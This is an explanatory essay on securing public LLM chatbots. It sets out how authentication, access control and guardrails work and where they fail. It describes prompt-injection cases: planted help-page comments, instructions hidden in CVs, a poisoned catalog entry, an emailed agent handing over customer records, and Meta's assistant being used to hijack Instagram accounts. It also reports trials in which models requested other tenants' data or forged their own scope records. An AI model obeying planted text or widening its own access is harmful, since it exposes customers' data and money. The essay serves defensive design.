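# Authorization and guardrails in public chatbots: what they protect and what they leave exposed

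## How a public chatbot is built and what it exposes

A public chatbot is a program on a website or in a messaging app that answers, in ordinary language, whatever a visitor types. Since late 2022, companies and governments have released many chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Many of these chatbots can also take actions. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, lists the common ones: looking up an order, updating a customer's profile, and emailing a copy of the conversation.

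Operators usually protect a public chatbot by controlling access, so that only authorized people can see a record or trigger an action, and by filtering the text that goes in and comes out. Many product teams believe these two measures together are enough. Whether they are depends first on how the chatbot's parts fit together and on what an outsider could do by misusing it.

This section uses the example of an invented retailer that sells kitchen goods online and has a chatbot on its website. The chatbot answers questions using the shop's help pages, where customers can leave comments. It looks up orders for customers who have signed in, and it refunds up to $50 for goods that arrive damaged. Anyone can open the chat without an account.

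### The path of one message

Dana, a customer, signs in, opens the chat and asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. A script on the page sends her message to the retailer's server with a session cookie, a small piece of data that the server issued when she signed in. The server will answer any program that sends requests in the same format, so a length limit or a menu of buttons on the page restricts only the people who use the page. In 2026 a developer worked out the protocol behind the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, and a second developer connected the bot to a programming tool, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026).

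On the server, the input guardrail checks Dana's message first. A guardrail is any check that inspects text going into or coming out of the model and can block or change it. It may be a list of banned words or a guardrail classifier, which is a trained model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. Dana's message is a complaint about a kettle, so it passes.

Next, ordinary software assembles the prompt, the whole text that the model will receive. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's instructions about tone, returns policy and the available tools. The software then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, which it resends each time. It also searches the help pages for passages that resemble Dana's message and pastes in the page on damaged goods, including the customer comments. It adds her new message as well. Each piece has a role label, such as "system"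 or "user", and a template then joins the pieces. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, documentation from a company that hosts openly available models, describes this step as converting a list of messages into a single string.

The model continues that string one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A later version of the same documentation, Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, stresses that all such models work this way, whether or not they were trained for chat.

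The model can produce either a reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that ordinary software carries out. In Dana's case, it first produces a tool call. The software looks up her latest order, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The second run produces another tool call, for a refund of $34, and the payment code sends the money. The third run produces a sentence for Dana to read. That sentence goes through the output guardrail and on to her browser, which may turn parts of it into links or images. This last step also carries some risk. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, slides from the team at the chip maker NVIDIA that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise operators to strip links out of model output.

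The retailer's output guardrail ran only after the refund had gone through. This layout is common. Sharbat, a security researcher, says in an article preserved on the website mbgsec (2025) that customer-service agents often have one filter on input and another on output, but none between the model and its tools.

### One stream of text

The labels in the prompt indicate how much authority each part has. The system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. A help page is supposed to inform the answer, but its text is not supposed to be treated as instructions. Model makers train their models to follow this ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for model behavior, says that every instruction has an authority level and that the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict.

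That is a request to the model, and no separate mechanism stands behind it. When a computer's file system refuses to let a guest delete a file, the refusal does not depend on how the guest phrases the command. A role label, by contrast, is more text in the same stream, which training has made the model likely to respect. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts it flatly: current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. (Databases, the comparison in his title, can enforce one.)

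*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped each of a set of web passages in every role label and trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label was present. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written-out reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifier put the reasoning passages at 85% "own reasoning" on average. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's label, which showed that the style of the text had outweighed the label.

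This was one conversation in one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others, and it affected how the models behaved. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data through planted text, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Training still helps. In a separate test, in which models summarized a web page containing a conventional planted command, most of the models obeyed the command in no more than 2% of attempts. However, a low rate in a test shows only that a model tends to ignore such commands, not that it is unable to obey them.

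The main attacks on chatbots follow from this. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct if the user types the text into the chat, and indirect if the text is in other material the model reads, in which case the attacker may never open the chat. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's software will give the CV to a model for scoring. At the retailer, a stranger could leave a comment addressed to the chatbot under the page on damaged goods. Weeks later, the software would paste that comment into Dana's prompt, and Dana would have no way of knowing. Lynch and Harang show a similar case in which one planted entry in a product catalog leads the chatbot to send shoppers who ask about a product to the attacker's website.

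A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. Writers disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, according to the security trade publication SC Media. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. The difference matters little, because "jailbreak" describes the result, forbidden content, while "prompt injection" describes the method, getting the model to obey text it should not, and a single message can be both.

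### Who is asking, what they may do, and what the text contains

Authentication establishes who is making a request. When Dana types her password and the server matches her session to account 4471, the retailer has authenticated her. If she had skipped the sign-in, the chatbot would still have answered her questions about returns, but the retailer would not have known who was asking.

Authorization, or access control, decides whether an identified party may see a given record or perform a given action. Suppose Dana asks about order 88213. Before returning anything, the lookup code compares the account number on that order with hers, 4471, and refuses if they differ. This is a deterministic check, a rule in ordinary code whose result doesn't depend on how the request is worded. If the order is Dana's, the check passes even if her message contains threats.

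A guardrail checks the text of messages. The retailer's input guardrail might block a message that threatens the staff, and its output guardrail might redact anything that looks like a card number. Neither checks whether order 88213 belongs to Dana. If she asked politely about a neighbor's order, the guardrails would treat the question the same way as one about her own.

Teams often write rules into the system prompt, such as "discuss only the signed-in customer's orders" and "never refund more than $50", and mistake them for authentication, authorization or a guardrail. These rules are instructions in the same stream of text as Dana's message and the stranger's comment, and the model will usually follow them. But they don't identify the user, as authentication does, no code checks an action against them before it runs, as authorization requires, and they can't inspect or block text, as a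 guardrail does.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. In its example, a bank's system prompt contains a $5,000 limit on a customer's daily transactions. A customer could read the limit, but OWASP considers it a more basic fault that the application leaves an authorization decision to the model. Hiding the wording would not help much, since an attacker can work out most of the rules by sending messages and observing the responses. The retailer's $50 limit therefore belongs in the payment code, which can reject a $51 refund whatever the model outputs. The system prompt remains a reasonable place for tone and the returns policy, where an occasional lapse does little harm.

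### Four kinds of exposure

A chatbot's exposure is every way an outsider can cause harm by talking to it or by planting text that it reads. There are four kinds of exposure, and the retailer has all of them.

The first is disclosed data. Whatever the software puts into the prompt, or lets the model fetch, may come out in a reply. Lynch and Harang give this as a design rule: "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it." For the retailer, that includes order histories and addresses. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes a 2025 test by the security firm Zenity, which built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey. Zenity built it on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform and connected it to a test copy of a customer database. When the researchers emailed the agent, it sent back the customer records without anyone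 at the company clicking on anything. No real customer lost data, but the test revealed a real flaw in the platform. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own summary, adds that Microsoft paid a bounty of $8,000 and that the text they used no longer works.

Unauthorized actions are the second kind. Here the retailer could lose money by refunding people who bought nothing. The largest case so far involved Meta's support assistant for Instagram, which was meant to help people regain access to their accounts. Between about April 17 and May 31, 2026, outsiders used it to take over as many as 20,225 other people's accounts, according to a company filing described in The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. Meta calls that figure an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that vandals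 briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House.

Meta's filing indicates that one path through the code sent password reset links to whatever email address the requester gave, without checking that the address belonged to the account. Early coverage instead said that hackers had tricked the bot, and a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared such bots to human support staff, whom a caller can persuade. The difference matters when deciding what to fix, because engineers can completely repair a missing check in code.

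A chatbot's actions can also harm people outside the chat. Heaton reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service bots and earned over $50,000 in bounties. De Ceukelaire found that some bots would email a third party a "transcript" that amounted to a phishing message, sent from the company's own address.

The third kind of exposure is harmful or binding statements. A reply can do damage even if it leaks no data and calls no tool. It might be abusive and end up in a screenshot, give dangerous advice, or state a returns policy that the retailer does not have. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, notes that chatbots have invented company policies and that this has led to lawsuits, including one over Air Canada's bot. This can happen without an attacker, since a model can make up a policy for a customer who asked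 in good faith.

The fourth is cost or outage. The operator pays for the computing time behind every reply, and a flood of requests can slow the service for everyone else. Chipotle's bot would write computer code for anyone who asked, and the project that connected it to a programming tool advertised the result as free AI. Chipotle soon changed its system to stop this. A law professor told Gizmodo that the company's costs had hardly changed, so the case shows that outsiders could use the bot for their own work, but not that this cost Chipotle much. On its page, the project also invited others to do the same to the bots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

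It is hard to say which kind does the most damage. The 2026 edition of OWASP's ten leading risks for LLM applications, published in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency (a model with more tools or permissions than its job needs) third. Runaway consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh. By recorded incidents alone, however, prompt injection would not have made the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation is near the top when OWASP ranks by incidents. OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if serious attempts were rare.

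### When anyone can talk to it

On the open web, the retailer does not know who is typing, and a visitor whose attack fails can try again. The same chatbot on a company's internal network would have a few hundred users, and the employer could identify any of them and, if necessary, dismiss them.

Attackers can improve their odds just by repeating an attack. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and more than 99% in 500. Real tries are not independent. Sending the same failed message again may achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. Still, a failure rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot used only by employees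 can make a successful attack nearly certain in a public one. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and so recommends that operators log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while someone is still refining it.

Attackers also share the methods they find. Instructions for the Instagram takeover circulated on the messaging service Telegram, so most people who used the method did not have to discover it themselves. Targets are also easy to find. The Zenity researchers used public information to locate more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet.

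OWASP advises operators to cap the number of requests that any one source can make in a given period. This limits cost and slows an attacker who works from one place, but an anonymous visitor can get around the cap by coming back from a different network address. If the retailer required everyone to sign in before chatting, it could count requests by account and close an attacker's account. However, anyone could still open another account in a minute with a new email address. Requiring sign-in also wouldn't stop the stranger who left a comment under the help page, because that person doesn't need to open the chat.

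## The argument that authorization and guardrails are enough

Suppose the retailer's product team has done its work well. The lookup code compares account numbers before it returns an order, the payment code rejects any refund above $50, and a commercial guardrail screens every message, help page and reply. If a colleague asked whether the chatbot was safe to launch, the team could answer with four premises and a conclusion:

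1. The chatbot can reach only what the person talking to it may see or do.
2. Guardrails recognize the inputs and outputs that must be stopped.
3. What one layer misses, another catches.
4. Harm comes only through unauthorized access or recognizably forbidden content.

Therefore, the chatbot's exposure is closed.

This argument is a reconstruction, and some teams would defend only parts of it, but reliance on guardrails is common. The software company Red Hat, in *Beyond guardrails*, calls them the most common mitigation against prompt injection, though it thinks they have fallen short so far.

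### "Closed" and "reduced"

Read strictly, the conclusion means that no outsider can cause harm by talking to the chatbot or by planting text that it reads. A weak reading is that outsiders succeed less often, or do less damage, than they would without the two controls. The premises also have strict and weak readings. Premise 2, for instance, may mean that guardrails recognize all the text they should stop, or most of it.

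Controls that blocked 99 of every 100 attempts at a fraudulent refund would greatly reduce a public chatbot's exposure but not eliminate it. That difference is large because visitors can keep trying.

### The record of access control

Premise 1 has the longest track record. Online shops used checks like the one on order 88213 to keep customers out of each other's orders well before chatbots arrived, and programmers can repair a check that fails.

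The history of SQL injection is also encouraging. In that attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. David C traces the first descriptions to the 1990s and the peak to around 2010. After a decade of breaches, developers had moved to better defaults, mainly parameterized queries, which ensure that the database can never run the user's text as a command. This rule in ordinary code has made SQL injection rare on websites.

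David C tells this story as a warning, because he doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. But Premise 1 doesn't depend on such a fix, because the access check sits outside the model. TechRadar's *Zero Trust*, an opinion column, concludes from this that checks that ignore the prompt altogether are "making it impossible for a compromised prompt to escalate into a data exposure."

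The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, makes a more careful case for access control. It warns in *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* that "you can't filter away broken authorization," and recommends combining access control with least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. But it expects these measures to reduce the attack surface and limit what a compromised login can do, which is a weaker claim than saying they are enough.

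### What guardrail vendors promise

The support for premise 2 comes from test scores and vendors' descriptions of their products. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* advertises a score of 97.7% on one benchmark. The default model in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* caught 98.6% of the bad cases in a test set that OpenAI generated, and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

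OpenAI's guardrail also checks the model's tool calls, which many operators leave unchecked. Before the software runs each call, the guardrail compares it with what the user asked for. If someone asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model tries to wire money, the guardrail flags the transfer. The retailer's team could put a similar check in front of the payment code.

The big cloud companies sell guardrails that an operator can switch on. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that scans prompts and replies for injection attempts, hate speech, personal data and malicious links. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for attacks in users' messages and in documents the model reads. Microsoft's *Quickstart* describes a customer-service company that adds Prompt Shields to its chatbots, a scenario close to the retailer's. It gives the outcome as "preventing the chatbot from generating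 responses that could harm users or breach policies."

Strict promises like this are easy to find, and so are weaker ones from the same companies. The table compares the two for Google, Microsoft (from its blog post *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*), the security firm Check Point (from *AI Guardrails*, which covers the product formerly called Lakera Guard) and Amazon's cloud business (from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*).

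| Vendor | Wording that fits "closed" | Wording that fits "reduced" |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | "Your attempt to compromise the system fails" | Screens each message without the conversation's history; does not decode encoded text |
| Microsoft | The insurer AXA "prevents prompt injection attacks" | "defends against many kinds of prompt injection attacks" |
| Check Point | "blocking attackers and preventing harm to end users" | At the strictest setting, "very few false negatives, if any" |
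| AWS | "provably truthful responses" | Identifies correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy" |

Both wordings in each pair come from the same page. The strict wording tends to appear where the company describes the product's purpose or a satisfied customer, and the weaker wording where it describes settings and limits. A product manager and an engineer could read the same page and form different versions of premise 2.

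The vendors' documentation also allows for some misses. Google suggests starting prompt-injection detection at a medium or high threshold, so that the filter blocks fewer harmless messages but also lets through text it rates as only slightly suspicious. Microsoft includes troubleshooting steps for customers whose Prompt Shields fail to detect an expected attack. Of the four, AWS words its technical documentation most carefully. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says the product will "help detect and filter" unwanted content and describes its detection of personal data as probabilistic.

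Some third parties advise buyers to assume that guardrails only reduce the risk of prompt injection. In *Azure Prompt Shields*, Mozilla.ai, which makes developer tools, tells users of its connector for Microsoft's product to treat it as a useful signal and "not a complete mitigation." David C goes further, advising buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

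### Layers, and what official guidance recommends

A team that accepts all this can still rely on premise 3. Security engineers have long practiced defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not give an attacker everything. If a jailbreak gets past the retailer's input guardrail, the model may still refuse because of its training, and if it complies, the output guardrail may block the reply.

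Guidance for chatbots follows the same practice. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* recommends combining input validation, output filtering, authentication, access control and least privilege, and warns that prompts alone cannot prevent every kind of misuse. SC Media reports that OWASP also recommends filtering and least privilege.

Government guidance also backs both controls. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned, includes among its example organizations a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. He lists access control among the measures that "could help to mitigate" misuse. The European standard for AI security, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines guardrails as constraints "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment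 with ethical or operational guidelines." This definition describes what guardrails are for without asserting that any particular one succeeds, although the phrase sounds like the strict reading when taken on its own.

France's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, come closest to endorsing the team's two controls by name. Their joint paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, applies zero trust to chatbots, meaning that a system should verify every request, even one from inside its own network. The first of its six principles is authentication and authorization, and the second is restricting input and output. The other four are sandboxing (running software in isolation to limit the damage it can do), monitoring, threat intelligence and awareness. If the first two were enough, an operator would have little need for the other four. The agencies also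 warn that even operators who follow all six may face "residual risks," according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025).

Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* summarizes the BSI's separate advice on attacks against language models, which also recommends filtering. According to the summary, such measures make attacks harder but do not guarantee immunity. OWASP considers it unclear whether any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection exists, and lists measures to lessen its impact. A team can therefore cite official support for using both controls, but this guidance does not support the claim that they are enough.

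### Where harm is supposed to come from

Teams may never state premise 4, but without it the other premises would not rule out harm that neither control checks for. The premise is plausible because it matches the usual idea of a security failure, in which somebody broke a rule about access or content. Of the four kinds of exposure, disclosed data and unauthorized actions seem to belong under access, and harmful statements under content.

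Cost and outages fit these two categories less well. People got Chipotle's ordering bot to write computer code, but the chat was open to everyone and the code was harmless. The team can fairly reply by broadening both categories. Sotiropoulos pairs access control with "rate-based permissions," so a flood of requests can count as unauthorized use. AWS lets operators define denied topics, and Google gives the example of a support bot that may not discuss competitors. The retailer could add programming to its denied topics.

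Invented policies can also go into the content category. AWS sells a "grounding" check that compares a reply with the source material and can block claims the source does not support. If a chatbot promised a 90-day return window when the help page gave 30 days, this check might catch the mistake, even without an attack.

The categories can be only so broad, though. If "forbidden content" meant any text that later turned out to cause harm, premise 4 would be true by definition and would give the team no assurance. The word "recognizably" rules out that reading because it requires that a guardrail be able to identify a message it should block before the harm happens, from the text and whatever reference material it has.

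### Why only the strict readings yield the conclusion

By premise 4, any harm that an outsider might try to cause through the chatbot must come through unauthorized access or recognizably forbidden content. Premise 1 rules out the first and premise 2 rules out the second. No such harm remains, so the exposure is closed.

The argument is valid, but its premises must hold without exception. If harm only *usually* comes in one of the two ways, the controls may not cover the rest. If the chatbot only *usually* stays within what the person may see, it sometimes reaches a neighbor's order. The other layers cannot reliably make up for that, because a guardrail that checks text cannot determine whose order it is.

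If premise 2 held without exception, premise 3 would be unnecessary, because no forbidden text would be left for another layer to catch. The team includes premise 3 because it, like the vendors, expects guardrails to miss some forbidden text. But once premise 2 allows misses, the argument works only if another layer catches every one of them. A second layer that catches most of the misses reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

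The weak premise that these controls reduce the risk supports a weak but useful conclusion, that the chatbot is safer with them. It doesn't establish how much exposure remains or whether the retailer can tolerate it, so a team that concludes "the chatbot is safe" has switched to a stronger reading of the premise. David C advises asking whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk and, if it can't, considering that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the job. The risk may well be tolerable for a chatbot that refunds up to $50, but it is harder to accept for one that can hand over an account.

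### What would count against each premise

One well-documented exception refutes a strict premise, but refuting a weak one requires measurement, such as a comparison showing that attackers do about as well with the control as without it.

A missing check is evidence against premise 1 only for the chatbot that lacks it, as Meta's support assistant did. Stronger evidence would be a case in which every check ran as its programmers intended and an outsider still obtained a record or an action they had no right to. The design of many chatbots makes such a case worth looking for. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, reports that many applications let a single model run any available function in any context.

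Google has in effect conceded an exception to premise 2 for its own product when used alone, since a filter that does not decode encoded text cannot be relied on to recognize a forbidden request inside it. A sharp drop in scores on test material unlike the vendor's own would be evidence against the weak reading. OpenAI's 1,000 test conversations were synthetic, and half of them contained a violation, presumably a far higher share than a shop's chatbot would see.

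Text that passed every layer would refute premise 3 on its strict reading. The weak reading depends more on whether the layers tend to miss the same things. Two guardrails trained on similar examples may miss the same text, in which case the second adds less protection than you would expect from its own score.

Premise 4 would fail if someone caused harm through a request he was entitled to make, in words that no reviewer could have marked as forbidden. A possible example is a signed-in customer who politely writes that his kettle arrived cracked when it is fine. He is allowed to ask for a refund on his own order, and his message could match Dana's word for word.

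## What an access check guarantees and whose permissions it applies

According to premise 1, the chatbot can reach only what the person talking to it may see or do. Ordinary code can enforce this without exception by checking every tool call the model produces before the call runs. The code takes the account number from the server's session, looks up what that account may see or do, and rejects any call that goes beyond that. No wording of a message can widen the sender's permissions, because a message can influence which calls the model produces but can't alter the session or the list of permissions that the code uses.

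Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, give a formal version of this guarantee for software that many businesses share. Each business is a "tenant", and none may see another's data. Let *p* be the signed-in person, *E*(*p*) the set of tenants whose data *p* may see, and σ any sequence of tool calls in *p*'s session. The requirement is:

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over all *t* in *E*(*p*)

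This means that everything the calls return must be data that *p* may see. If each of the retailer's customers counts as a tenant, *E*(*p*) for Dana contains only account 4471, so no sequence of calls may return anyone else's orders. The researchers assume that the attacker controls the model completely and chooses every tool and argument. A check that meets the requirement under that assumption works equally well whether the model obeys every planted instruction or almost none.

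The guarantee fails if a tool has no check, if the check uses the wrong party's permissions, or if restricted data enters the prompt other than through a tool call, and all three happen in practice.

### Four places for the same rule

Suppose order 88213 belongs to Dana's neighbor, and Dana asks the chatbot where it is. The retailer wants customers to see only their own orders. Its programmers can put that rule in the system prompt, in the search that fetches text for the prompt, in the lookup tool, or in the order database.

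| Where the rule is | What happens to Dana's request | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model usually declines | Any typed or planted text that leads the model to make the call anyway |
| Search | The software doesn't paste the neighbor's records into the prompt | A call to the lookup tool, which doesn't use the search |
| Lookup tool | The code compares the account number on the order with 4471 and returns an error | The same order through another tool that lacks the comparison |
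| Order database | The database returns nothing, whichever tool sent the query | Everything, if the tools connect under a login that may read all orders |

Enforcing an access rule at a lower layer of the system leaves fewer places where it can be forgotten. Baig and colleagues point out that if each tool does its own filtering, a system with *n* tools and *m* tables of customer data has on the order of *n* × *m* places where a programmer can leave the filter out. A missing filter produces no error message, and the tool returns other people's data.

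They describe two remedies. The database can apply the filter itself, or programmers can send every query through a single module that adds it. A query that bypasses the module returns every tenant's data, whereas one that tries to bypass the database's own filter gets an error. The live system they measured still used the module, the weaker option. Filtering inside the database requires changing a production database, which not every team has the authority to do. It can also be slow. One way of writing the filter made a query 57 times slower because the database could no longer use its index, and the researchers had to rewrite the query to recover the speed.

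*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on chatbots that query company databases, recommends separately checking whose record the user wants, which area of the business it belongs to and which fields the user may see. All three checks should run outside the model and before the query. The first should also run before the chatbot asks the user to choose between matching records. If Dana asked about "Sam's order" and the chatbot asked which of two customers named Sam she meant, it would already have disclosed both names.

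### Hardy's compiler

An access check can run on every request and still protect nothing if it checks the wrong party's permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

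The operating system's check worked as designed. It applied the compiler's permissions, although the customer who ran the compiler had no permission to write to the billing file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which someone can get to use permissions that they themselves lack.

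Hardy considered several repairs. The compiler could have refused file names in its home directory, but some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the name of the billing file, but that wasn't the only sensitive file, and the list of refused names would have kept growing. Tymshare did add a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

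His preferred solution was a capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, even if they knew the file's name.

MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, defines the problem more generally as a program passing on a request without preserving who originally made it, so that the request appears to come from the program itself. MITRE recommends forwarding the original requester's identity all the way to the target.

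### Whose order the model asks for

A chatbot easily becomes a confused deputy. Its software needs a login to the retailer's order database, and the quickest solution is a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. Since the chatbot serves every customer, the service account can read every order. Suppose the lookup tool takes an account number and an order number, and the model fills in both. When the model requests the neighbor's order, the database checks whether the service account may read it and allows the request. The model's output alone then determines whose order comes back.

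A programmer might add a check that the caller is entitled to the account the model named. Checking that account against Dana's session works because her session covers only one account. The check fails when the login behind the request covers many. Baig and colleagues give the example of an operator with several hotels. While the operator is working on one hotel, planted text can lead the model to request another hotel's records, and the check passes because the operator is allowed to see both. A single successful injection therefore exposes everything the login covers, however narrow the task was.

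The researchers tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one part, the tool accepted a tenant's identifier from the model and validated it correctly. Given a plausible pretext, the models requested data outside the scope of the task in 26 of 41 trials, and the service returned the data all 26 times, even though every check ran as its programmers intended. The login did have permission to see the data, so this isn't quite a counterexample to premise 1. But the same mechanism produces one if the login is a service account and the person in the chat is a stranger.

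They recommend removing the account identifier from the tool's inputs. At the retailer, the lookup tool would accept only an order number, and the software would add account 4471 from the session, so the model could not name another customer. If a user has several accounts, a separate tool can list them, and the server can check that the user's choice is on the list. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the model can choose only among things the user already has.

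In 12 of 56 trials in the experiment, the model got around the remedy and exceeded its scope by forging a new record of that scope, because the record was stored where the model could write. The scope has to come from something the model can't alter, such as a token that the sign-in system has cryptographically signed.

An access check written in ordinary code can also have bugs, and because the check is deterministic, a bug can make it give the wrong answer every time. While building their system, the researchers found that its parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, so permissions that looked different to an administrator all referred to the same tenant. They fixed this by accepting only the digits 0 to 9.

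### Assistants with more access than their users

Real products have the same flaw. At the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Beede, in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, presented a month-long test of two AI assistants that companies' employees use in the messaging app Slack, one for IT and security questions and one for programming. The assistants acted through service accounts that had more access than they needed, instead of using the requesting employee's permissions. One kept its access to the code-hosting site GitHub after the user explicitly disconnected it, so a check must use current permissions rather than those from sign-in. Beede also got an assistant to post a phishing message to a channel that all staff could read.

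In another of Beede's findings, an assistant in a thread with several people leaked other employees' email and video-meeting data. Checking only the requester's permissions would not necessarily prevent this, because the requester may be entitled to an answer that others in the thread can read but should not see. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes that the software use verified identities to determine who is present, and include in the prompt only what that audience may see. Beede's summary shows that these flaws reached products in daily use, but it covers only two assistants and gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how common the flaws are.

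In Zenity's 2025 Copilot Studio demonstration, the confused deputy was a customer-service agent that outsiders could email. The researchers had no login to the customer database, but the agent did, so it could send them the records. CX Today reports that they also got the agent to reveal its internal tools and private knowledge. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said this kind of hijacking can't be fixed and companies will have to manage it.

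He may be right about the hijacking, but the loss of the records is a separate problem. If the agent could have accessed only the records of the person emailing it, a hijacked agent could not have handed over anyone else's. Limiting access this way would require reliably verifying who sent each email, and the sender's address is not enough because senders can fake it.

### The Instagram takeovers

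In March 2026, Meta announced that it was bringing its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other important account maintenance. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives April 17 as the date the account takeovers began. Meta disabled the assistant on May 31, the day it discovered them.

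Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the fullest account of the flaw. When someone locked out of an account asked the assistant for a password reset link, the system should have compared the email address they gave with the one on the account. Because it didn't compare them properly, a stranger could receive the link, set a new password and, on many accounts, sign in.

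The intruders could then read private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what information, if any, they had accessed. SecurityWeek reported that criminals had sold some of the accounts, and listed the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior US Space Force official among the victims.

Two-factor authentication protected many people. It requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta, an intruder with a new password could get in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The protection worked because the sign-in software enforced it, and nothing said to the assistant could affect that software.

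MacRumors (2026) reported early on that some takeovers appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication. It also cited a claim that hackers had known about the method since March, weeks before the official start date. If the takeovers did bypass two-factor authentication, Meta's total of 20,225 accounts is too low, because it includes only accounts without that protection. But Meta calls the total an upper bound, so it could instead be too high.

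In the letter, Meta said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug "in a separate code path". Others blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that Meta had probably blocked one tactic, that many others remain and "cannot be blocked as a class", and that LLM chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, because Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could skip the entire recovery process and people had simply asked it to do so.

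If Meta has described the bug correctly, Schneier's argument is too broad for this action. A working comparison in the recovery code would have blocked every tactic for getting the link sent to a new address, including ones nobody has thought of. Even if the assistant had agreed to every request, the link would still have gone to the owner's mailbox.

But Meta's distinction between the tool and the code path is hard to maintain. The same letter describes disabling the assistant as "removing the vulnerable code path from production", which suggests that the assistant was the way to reach the faulty code. Meta also chose to let anonymous visitors use the assistant to start a reset. A missing check is unusually harmful in account recovery because the person asking is not signed in, so the company can verify them only by comparing what they provide with what it has on file.

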